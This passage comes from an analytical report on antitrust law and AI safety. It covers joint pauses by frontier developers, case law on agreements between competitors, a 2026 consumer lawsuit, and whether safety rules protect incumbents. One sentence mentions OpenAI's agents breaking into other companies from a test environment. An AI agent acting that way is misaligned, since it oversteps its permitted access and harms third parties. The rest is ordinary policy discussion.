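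Antitrust is weaker still when a company's partner is the government. A ministry that gives one developer a large exclusive contract is choosing a supplier, which is usually lawful. Companies may also lobby for laws that hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit genuine attempts to influence the government. The president appoints the people who run the Justice Department, and an administration that relied on a leading developer might not want to sue it. State attorneys general could sue instead, as many did in the search case, but they have fewer lawyers and don't always win. In 2020, a court ruled against a group of states that had tried to stop T-Mobile from buying Sprint, another phone company, after federal officials had approved the deal.

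Finally, antitrust does little about political power that a company gains without harming competition. If a developer used a private model to write better campaign messages than anyone else, election law might apply, but the Sherman Act probably would not. The Act also does not require a company to release what it invents. In the mid-twentieth century, AT&T kept an answering machine and a speakerphone off the market because it feared they would hurt its telephone business.

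### Keeping entry open

Many supporters of antitrust accept that courts can't keep up with each new model, and want officials to focus on what every developer needs. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that chips and cloud services change more slowly than models. A case about them is therefore less likely to be out of date when it ends. Officials could try to make sure that any developer can buy chips, rent cloud services and reach customers on fair terms, even if they can't predict which developer will succeed.

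Early merger control fits this approach best. The Arm case protected access to chip designs without a finding that Nvidia had abused a monopoly, and it ended before the generative AI boom. *AI and Market Concentration*, a brief from the Open Markets Institute, recommends using existing merger laws in the United States, the EU and Britain against partnerships as well as full acquisitions. Congress could make this easier by requiring large companies to report big licensing and hiring deals in advance. But some startups attract investors partly because a large company might buy them, so blocking too many deals could reduce the number of new companies.

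In cloud computing, rules may work faster than lawsuits. From January 2027, an EU law will ban most charges for switching cloud providers, which should make it cheaper for a developer to leave. Von Thun would go further and consider separating the ownership of clouds from the ownership of models. That would probably require a new law, given the record of American courts on break-ups.

There is some historical support for opening up a shared resource. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% increase in later inventions outside telecommunications that built on those patents, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. The settlement also helped to create the American semiconductor industry, because former employees of AT&T's laboratories could build businesses on the transistor.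 But it did far less for competition in telephone service. The government had begun the case in 1949, and AT&T kept its telephone monopoly for almost three decades after settling.

A similar result in AI would still be valuable. Fair access to chips and clouds could let many companies build products that a dominant developer had neglected or held back, even if its own models stayed ahead. Fair access would not reveal what that developer was doing with its private models. It also would not reassure people who think too many developers are already racing each other, since its purpose is to let more in.

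## May rival developers agree to slow down?

A developer that slows down by itself breaks no antitrust law, but it risks losing customers to rivals that carry on. Most people who called for pacing in 2026 therefore wanted the leading developers to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors, and no American court has decided whether it allows an agreement to slow AI development.

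Competitors can behave alike without agreeing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that none of the companies had entered another's territory. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. If every frontier developer delayed its next model after a serious accident, the delays alone would not prove an agreement.

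But companies can also agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. Nobody could show that they had discussed the letter with one another, but the Court held it was enough that each knew the plan required joint action and took part.

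A conditional promise is harder to classify. Felstead quotes Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A developer that promises to stop when its own model fails a test decides alone. Anthropic's pause would depend on what its competitors do, so the statement looks more like an invitation to coordinate. An invitation that nobody accepts doesn't violate section 1, but the FTC has occasionally used its own, broader statute against one. In 2006 it brought and settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, whose chief executive had told investors on a conference call how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated.

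OpenAI's old promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival has a similar problem. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could assist the rival only if the rival agreed. Their agreement would then include a term that OpenAI stop competing.

### Why a slowdown resembles an output restriction

A joint pause is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so it looks like a limit on output, which courts ordinarily condemn under the per se rule.

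The college football case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, shows how such an agreement can avoid the per se rule and still be illegal. The colleges' association limited how many games each college could show on television, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued because they wanted to sell more. The Supreme Court accepted that teams must agree on some rules, but found that the television limits had little to do with holding contests, raised prices and gave viewers fewer games than they wanted. The association argued that it was protecting attendance at the stadiums, but the Court said the association had no right to protect live games from competition with televised ones.

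AI developers would find it hard to avoid the per se rule the way football teams have, because a team needs an opponent to play, while Anthropic can release a model without OpenAI's help.

Courts also hesitate to condemn a kind of agreement they have rarely seen. No court has judged an agreement to stop work after a failed safety test, so unfamiliarity may be the developers' best argument against the per se rule. However, the agreement itself has to be unfamiliar, not just the industry. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about health care to apply the per se rule. They lost because an agreement on fees is price fixing in any industry.

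Developers could also argue that pacing doesn't limit output, since a company whose models improve slowly can still sell as much use of them as customers want. This argument is reasonable if the agreement is to slow down research, but weaker if it is to hold back a finished model, because customers can't buy that model until the delay ends.

Some terms would almost certainly increase the legal risk. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research. This would be price fixing however they spent the money. If two developers agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, they would be dividing the market. Even discussing when each company expects to finish its next model could help them compete less, so a meeting about safety can create legal risk before anyone has agreed to slow down.

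### Whether safety is a defence

A developer that avoids the per se rule still has to justify the agreement. A court may not accept the obvious justification, that the slowdown makes disaster less likely. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and make buildings and bridges dangerous.

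The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. The Court added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can cause serious harm too, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

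The Court applied the same reasoning to a group of dentists in 1986. They had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatment was necessary. They argued that insurers relying on X-rays alone might refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Court held that the dentists could not decide for everyone else that this information was too dangerous for insurers to have.

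A worked example shows what this means for a slowdown. Suppose that several developers agree to test a new model for three extra months. The new model would be worth $20 a month more to each subscriber than the old one, so the delay costs each subscriber $60. The testing removes flaws that would have done harm worth $240 per subscriber, but most of the victims would have been other people:

| Effect of the three-month delay | Subscribers | Everyone else | Total |
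|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from waiting | −$60 | $0 | −$60 |
| Harm avoided | +$40 | +$200 | +$240 |
| Net effect | −$20 | +$200 | +$180 |

The agreement benefits society but hurts the developers' customers. A court applying the rule of reason would probably give little weight to the $200, because it considers the agreement's effect on competition in the market it restrains. Race-to-the-bottom arguments are mainly about this kind of harm, which falls on people who never bought the product.

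Specialists disagree about how strict the engineers' case is. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts whether competitors could lawfully agree to slow the release of new abilities for safety's sake. One thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied that the Supreme Court had arguably forbidden weighing lost competition against safety in 1978, and that officials who accepted safety as a justification would soon have to consider many other social goals. The second reading fits the Court's language better. But the engineers had banned price competition on every job, dangerous or not, and a court might be more lenient toward a narrow agreement that took effect only when a test had found a specific danger.

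### Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrow agreement of this sort in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes their scheme, testers first check frontier models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers receive a warning and stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate the danger, add precautions, and resume work only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

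This scheme is narrower than a general limit on the rate of progress, because developers stop only after a model fails. How much narrower would depend on what counts as a "similar" model. Leading chatbots are alike in many ways, so a broad definition could stop most frontier development whenever one company's model failed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to set up the scheme. Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

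| Version | Why a developer stops when a rival's model fails | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It chooses to, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Shared auditor | It has promised the auditor that it will | Uncertain, but defensible |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised its rivals that it will | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Legal requirement | The law orders it to | None, if it only does what the law requires |

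If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge under antitrust law. But no developer can count on its rivals to pause too, so each has little reason to hold back. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

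A shared auditor is meant to give rival developers confidence without promises between them. Each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor and agrees to stop certain work if the auditor reports that any participating company's model has failed. Even so, a failure at one company would stop work at another, as it would under an ordinary agreement between them. Each developer would also probably sign only because it expected the others to sign, and a similar expectation led the Supreme Court to infer an agreement in *Interstate Circuit*.

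State attorneys general have asked the federal agencies to explain when competitors that use the same pricing software, perhaps from a common supplier, are acting together, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. A safety auditor shared by AI developers would raise a similar question, but it would have a better defence than a supplier of pricing software. If it were independent and applied objective tests published in advance, the developers couldn't easily use it to delay a model just because the model threatened their sales.

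In a pausing agreement, the developers make their promises to each other. They jointly hire a testing organisation, agree to report failures, and commit to stop. This version would do the most to reassure each company about its rivals, but it is also the version a court is most likely to treat as a plain restriction of output.

Felstead points out that the measures a pause needs are also evidence of an agreement between the companies and of its terms. These measures are clear commitments, notification when a model fails, checks that every company has stopped, and consequences for any that hasn't. Price-fixing cartels need much the same measures. In the 1990s, the makers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, secretly agreed on sales quotas. They reported their monthly sales to expose cheating, and planned for any company that had sold too much to buy from one that had sold too little. American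 prosecutors convicted several executives using tapes of the meetings where the companies discussed these arrangements.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could raise the same difficulty. An evaluator who publishes findings about one company's safety isn't enforcing an agreement between competitors. But if evaluators also told each developer whether the others were keeping to a shared limit on the pace of development, developers could trust the limit more, and it would be easier to prove that they had agreed to it.

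### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

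They say the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. They allege that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. Stan reports that they want triple damages, an order against the agreement and a jury trial. Triple damages could be large even if each customer lost little. If 30 million subscribers lost $2 each, for example, the damages would be $180 million. Each company that had joined the agreement would be liable for the full amount and would have no right under federal antitrust law to make the others pay their share.

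The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The confirmation they cite is a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one, as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

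The plaintiffs do not say that the companies' safety concerns are false. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. He and Amodei both think AI is extremely dangerous, but they disagree about whether its makers should be allowed to decide among themselves how to handle the danger.

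The evidence of an agreement looks weak. Musk did not say in his reply that SpaceXAI would do anything, and Hassabis approved only of the general direction. The essay set no rate of progress that the others could have accepted, and agreeing with an opinion isn't the same as promising to act on it. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes contact between competitors, but those talks may have been about safety tests, and Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI. *Interstate Circuit* would help the plaintiffs if the companies had slowed down after a public invitation, but *Twombly* will help the defendants if the plaintiffs can show only that several people said similar things.

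The plaintiffs may also struggle to prove harm. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's general index within weeks of the month the lawsuit was filed, and nobody can observe the models the companies would otherwise have built. A threat of future harm can be enough for a court to block an agreement, but the plaintiffs can recover damages only for a loss that has already happened. The companies can also argue that the July open letter, which the plaintiffs cite as an early sign of coordination, was a request to the government. The Sherman Act doesn't prohibit such requests, though a court might still accept the letter as background.

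No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026. A victory for the companies might do little to settle whether a slowdown is legal. If the judge found no agreement, the judge would not need to decide whether a real one, with a speed limit and inspectors, would have broken the law.

### Two cases about cleaner cars

Antitrust authorities have acted against agreements about technical progress before. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce air pollution from cars. It said they had had an agreement since 1953 not to compete in developing or installing these devices. The companies shared their patents free of charge, so none could get ahead of the others by inventing a better device.

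The government also accused the companies of agreeing on when to introduce pollution controls. One device returned polluting gases from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, to the engine. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted it to 1962 models nationwide but agreed in 1961 to wait until the 1963 models. They denied breaking the law. The case ended that October with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree barred the companies from restraining one another's work on pollution controls and made them license existing patents to anyone free of charge. Because there was no trial, the case did not create a binding precedent.

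In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had broken competition law. Their diesel cars used AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. A car with a bigger tank can use more of the liquid and clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but the tank takes up more space and costs more. At meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required.

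Volkswagen and BMW paid fines totalling €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the agreement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, without any fixing of prices or division of customers, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. It did not object to some of the companies' other cooperation, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

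Both cases show that the authorities will act against competitors that agree not to outdo one another technically, which puts an agreement to slow AI down at legal risk. European law is especially clear, since Article 101 mentions agreements that limit "technical development". The article would also apply to American developers if their slowdown affected the models they sold in Europe.

The carmakers were accused of delaying equipment that would have protected the public, and they had an obvious commercial reason, since the equipment cost money and few buyers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust. AI developers would be giving up sales to delay a product that might endanger the public. This difference would matter a great deal to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring a case, but it matters less in court, because the engineers also said they were protecting the public and still lost. On the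 usual measure of harm to customers, the AI agreement could even look worse, because subscribers would notice that they were still using last year's model, while many car buyers barely noticed the missing equipment.

The diesel case is a better guide to which terms are dangerous. The German companies treated the legal minimum as a maximum. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing to run the same ten safety tests and no more. An agreement on a minimum, such as 60 days of testing before release, leaves each company free to do more. It still restricts competition on speed, since no company can release a model after only 30 days of testing, but the developers could defend it as a safety standard. An agreement to cap monthly improvement would be much harder to defend that way.

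### The best case for a lawful slowdown

Developers would probably have the best chance of legally agreeing to a pause if they made it a small part of a joint testing programme. Courts are more tolerant of a restriction that helps a productive joint project work. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), two retailers had built a store to share, and each had promised not to sell the other's main products there. Judge Frank Easterbrook applied the rule of reason because the retailers might not have joined the project without those promises. Developers could similarly argue that nobody would let rivals test an unreleased model if those rivals could rush out their own version while the tested model was on hold.

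The trend in Supreme Court rulings also helps the developers somewhat. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, notes in comments to regulators that *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) confirmed that most agreements among competitors fall under the rule of reason. Under that rule, a court would first ask whether the pause substantially harmed competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receive 95% of what businesses spend on building with AI models through programming interfaces, according to Menlo Ventures' figures for 2026, so a pause by all three would leave customers with few comparable alternatives. The developers' best answer is that the pause would be short and cover only models that had failed a test, and that customers could keep using existing ones.

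The developers would then have to show a benefit to competition, and the engineers' case rules out the argument that competition is too dangerous. A better argument is that customers can't tell how safe a model is, so a developer that spends more on safety can't easily charge for it. A shared test would let customers compare models, giving companies a reason to compete on safety as well as ability. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition when they rest on objective expert judgement. But it ruled against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring, which had joined other makers in packing a standards meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic pipes out of an influential safety code. Developers would therefore need to keep their sales staff away from the tests.

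A plaintiff would reply that developers could inform customers just as well by publishing their test results, without pausing. This is the hardest objection to answer, because the plaintiff wins if a less restrictive agreement would achieve the same benefit. Developers could say that publication doesn't protect anyone from a model that does damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into other companies from a test environment. But the victims of such an accident may not be customers, and the court may refuse to count the benefit of protecting them.

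The developers' case for a delay would be stronger because customers would suffer in a disaster too. In the earlier example, the three-month delay left each subscriber with a net loss of $20. Suppose that testing also cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and that a catastrophe would cost each subscriber $10,000. That adds $100 to the benefit, so each subscriber now gains $80 from the delay, even if the court ignores everyone else. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to pauses triggered by testing when the risks are this severe. But the benefit would be hard to prove, because nobody can measure a one-point change in the risk of something that has never happened.

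European law gives developers a more encouraging precedent. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models for the European market. It estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. The agreement removed products from the market, as a pause would, and the Commission considered benefits to people who weren't buying washing machines. But buyers also recovered the extra cost through lower electricity bills, so the Commission did not have to approve an agreement that left customers worse off.

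Under existing case law, a general limit on the rate of progress would probably be illegal in the United States, while a short pause tied to an independent safety test has a reasonable chance of being legal. That may not be enough to satisfy a company's lawyers. Felstead expects them to worry about years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, even if the company would eventually win. A three-month pause could be over long before a court decided whether it was legal.

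## Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Developers that tested or delayed their models because a law required it would run little antitrust risk. But such a law can shelter them from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps newcomers out, and critics now suspect the same motive behind almost every safety rule that a leading AI developer supports.

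### How a rule could favour large companies

Suppose that the tests, paperwork and security required by a safety law cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $50 billion, and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. (Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, already earns more than the first.) Much depends on how the law spreads the cost:

| Rule | Cost at $50 billion of revenue | Cost at $5 billion | Cost at $100 million |
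|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer spends $50 million | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| Same, but developers earning under $500 million are exempt | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Every developer pays 0.1% of its revenue | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption helps the smallest company but not the mid-sized one, which is the more serious rival to the leader and still pays ten times as large a share as the leader does.

Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a company can afford, though, because a start-up may have almost no sales but billions of dollars from investors. If it plans to spend $2 billion on training, a $50 million compliance bill adds 2.5%, which is unlikely to stop it. DeepSeek reported training V3 for about $5.6 million, so the same bill would have been about nine times the cost of the training run. A flat compliance cost is therefore hardest on followers that train models cheaply, and their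 models do much to hold down the leader's prices.

Delay could matter more than paperwork. If a regulator takes six months to license each new model, an established developer can keep selling its old one. A start-up that has no product yet and spends $20 million a month will spend $120 million before its first sale. But the leader's new model also has to wait six months, and the best open-weight model was recently only about three months behind. Licensing could protect the leader from start-ups at home while helping a foreign rival that the regulator can't reach.

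Large companies may also shape the tests. They can spare staff to sit on committees, and those staff will tend to recommend the methods their companies already use. A newcomer then has to build the kind of testing department its rivals built years ago, even if a cheaper method would find the same dangers. Companies can have this effect without packing a meeting, the tactic the makers of steel pipes used.

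### Evidence from other industries

The most relevant evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Their software visited the sites throughout 2018, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site connected to.

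They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. Ten companies with 10% each give 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 100² = 10,000. For all suppliers together, the index rose from 146 to 171 in the week after the law took effect.

| Measure | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | −14.4% | +0.3% |
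| Advertising suppliers per website | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration, all suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the entire increase, and without them the index fell by 6%. When websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

People who cite the 17% increase in concentration often leave out that it had almost vanished by the end of the year. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the later version published in *Management Science*, has the same headline figure. The increase was also from a very low level. An index of 171 is far below anything that would worry an antitrust official, although it would be higher if such different services weren't treated as one market. Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices, so they could not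 tell whether Google gained any market power.

The recovery is hard to interpret too. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, and websites may have gone back to their old suppliers once they noticed. Use of suppliers had also been growing before the law, and the study had no clean group of unaffected websites for comparison. The short-run result is much more reliable, because about three quarters of the drop in suppliers came within two days of the deadline.

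The small suppliers lost their customers, possibly because a well-known supplier looked legally safer, and compliance costs don't seem to have driven them out. Hospitals and banks could likewise avoid small AI developers if they worried about being blamed for a supplier's model. Exempting small developers from safety rules wouldn't solve that problem and could make it worse, since buyers might treat exempt developers as untested.

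Other studies found larger effects on entry. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studied American cement makers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Opening a plant became much more expensive, which reduced competition and cost society at least $810 million by Ryan's estimate. Ryan found that existing cement makers gained despite the cost of complying, because fewer newcomers entered the market.

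Cement is a closer parallel to frontier AI than website suppliers are, because cement makers and frontier AI developers both need a huge investment before their first sale. But a new cement plant competes in a local market, where one extra entrant makes a large difference. A safety rule would have to add a lot to the cost of entering frontier AI to be significant compared with the cost of chips.

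### Whom the current AI laws cover

California and New York have tried to spare newcomers by setting size thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, put their main duties on the same large companies. The EU's AI Act reaches much further down:

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
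| SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year, counting affiliates | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report on each new model and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Every provider of a general-purpose model, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and respect copyright; above the threshold, also test for and reduce serious risks | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

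The American laws would do little to keep rivals out. A developer earning less than $500 million has only light duties in California, even if it trains a frontier model, and publishing a safety plan probably costs far less than $50 million. The RAISE Act originally set its threshold by spending on compute, which could have covered a start-up with large investments and no sales. Amendments replaced this with California's revenue test.

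European law could burden small developers more than large ones because its threshold of 10²⁵ training operations ignores revenue. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At the same price per operation, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million, and 10²⁶ about $170 million. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a developer earning €100 million a year could be fined 15% of its revenue, while a giant could be fined at most 3%. Developers of open-weight models can skip part of the documentation if the model is below the threshold.

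A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes less accurate every year. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to exceed it. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will need an eighth as many in two years, and a developer could build it without reaching California's threshold. Officials in both places are supposed to review the thresholds.

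Revenue thresholds also have gaps. A company that kept a very capable model to itself might have no revenue from it, yet this is exactly the kind of company that worries people concerned about concentrated power. A sharp threshold can discourage growth too. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many French companies with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labour laws begin to apply. An AI developer is unlikely to turn away customers to avoid writing a safety plan, but it might consider doing so if crossing $500 million in revenue cost it $50 million, or 10% of that revenue.

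The lobbying record is also mixed evidence of regulatory capture. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. By 2026, OpenAI was instead proposing to write the California and New York laws, and a similar one from Illinois, into federal law and then stop states from making their own (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Companies that already follow such rules lose little when the rules become compulsory for everyone.

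### Amodei's principles and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a federal law. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | Main cost to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever training or internal use of a frontier model begins | Staff |
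| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training or release | Delay |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of an employee | Staff time and the risk of leaks |
| Limit on recursive self-improvement | A wait before a much more capable model can help to build the next one | Slower research |
| Pacing | No advance past set levels of capability without matching progress in safety | Some or all of a lead |

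David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his reasoning in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He said such rules could not work for the many small, custom models businesses are now building.

He is right about fixed costs, but a law limited to the frontier wouldn't impose them on those businesses. A bank that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents would not inherit the duties of whoever trained the original, because SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer only if it uses the 10²⁶ operations itself. Such a law would put nearly all of its costs on the leaders and none on their cheaper competitors.

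The objection is stronger if "near the frontier" includes companies such as Amazon and Xiaomi that are trying to catch up. They earn much less from AI than Anthropic or OpenAI, so paying for the same assessments and evaluators would take a larger share of their AI revenue. Unlike a start-up in their position, both have other businesses that can cover the expense. There will also be pressure to widen the law. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones people can download and strip of their safeguards. If Congress responded by applying all five principles to every developer, Sacks's criticism would be largely correct.

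*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals. Liability helps small companies because a developer whose model never hurts anyone pays little. But it also favours large ones, since customers may prefer a supplier rich enough to pay damages. Askell and colleagues pointed out that liability does little to restrain a developer that could not pay for the harm it caused.

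In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that following the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. This is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users and the money to comply would benefit greatly from protection against lawsuits.

### Speed limits and the order of the race

The principle most likely to preserve a lead is the waiting period. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself because of competitive pressure, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay very substantial, given that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according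 to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

Who gains from a required wait, as from any limit on pace, depends on which companies it covers. Anthropic's wait applies to a model that "advances the frontier", so a law with the same trigger would favour followers. If each developer instead had to wait whenever its new model was much better than its last one, the leader would stay ahead, with less risk of being overtaken by a rival's sudden improvement.

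Either effect could be small, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If a developer's current model makes its research twice as fast and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast, a 60-day wait sets the developer back only about five days. If the new model would make research four times as fast, the same wait sets it back 30 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Over several generations of models, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, so the proposal looks too weak to slow progress that much, and for the same reason it would do little to protect the leader.

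Safety rules that take effect at capability thresholds would probably be harder on the leader, which would reach each threshold first. The leader could keep its advantage only if passing a threshold took safety research that the others couldn't afford to repeat. Developers could prevent that by publishing their safety methods, which would hurt them far less than publishing their training methods.

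### The bill that critics called too weak

Six weeks before Amodei's second essay, Anthropic had faced nearly the opposite accusation. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The two documents differ a good deal:

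| Issue | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need no licence | Government testers or licensed outsiders |
| Blocking a model | The government must show a court that there is an imminent risk of catastrophe | Testing comes with power to block training or release |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |
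| Pacing | Left out | A waiting period and capability thresholds |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company eventually wanted. He said ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) thought this missed the point, because a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept (*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

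Weak regulation can serve an industry, as can expensive regulation. A mild federal law that cancelled stricter state laws would suit every large developer, even if it kept no competitors out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the leaked bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival bill, the Frontier Act, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced state law.

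The same bargain appears in other federal proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require safety disclosures and incident reports while restricting state laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the House draft the best federal framework so far, but harmful on balance as written because it overrides so much state law.

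A single national law on frontier safety would mainly spare companies above the threshold from following many different state laws, because California and New York already exempt most small developers from the expensive duties. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of a national law, that it would help small companies. Companies above the threshold may also have more to fear from the states in future. California's attorney general and a state senator have just introduced a bill to set speed limits on AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. Federal legislation has largely stalled, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

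### The details that decide who benefits

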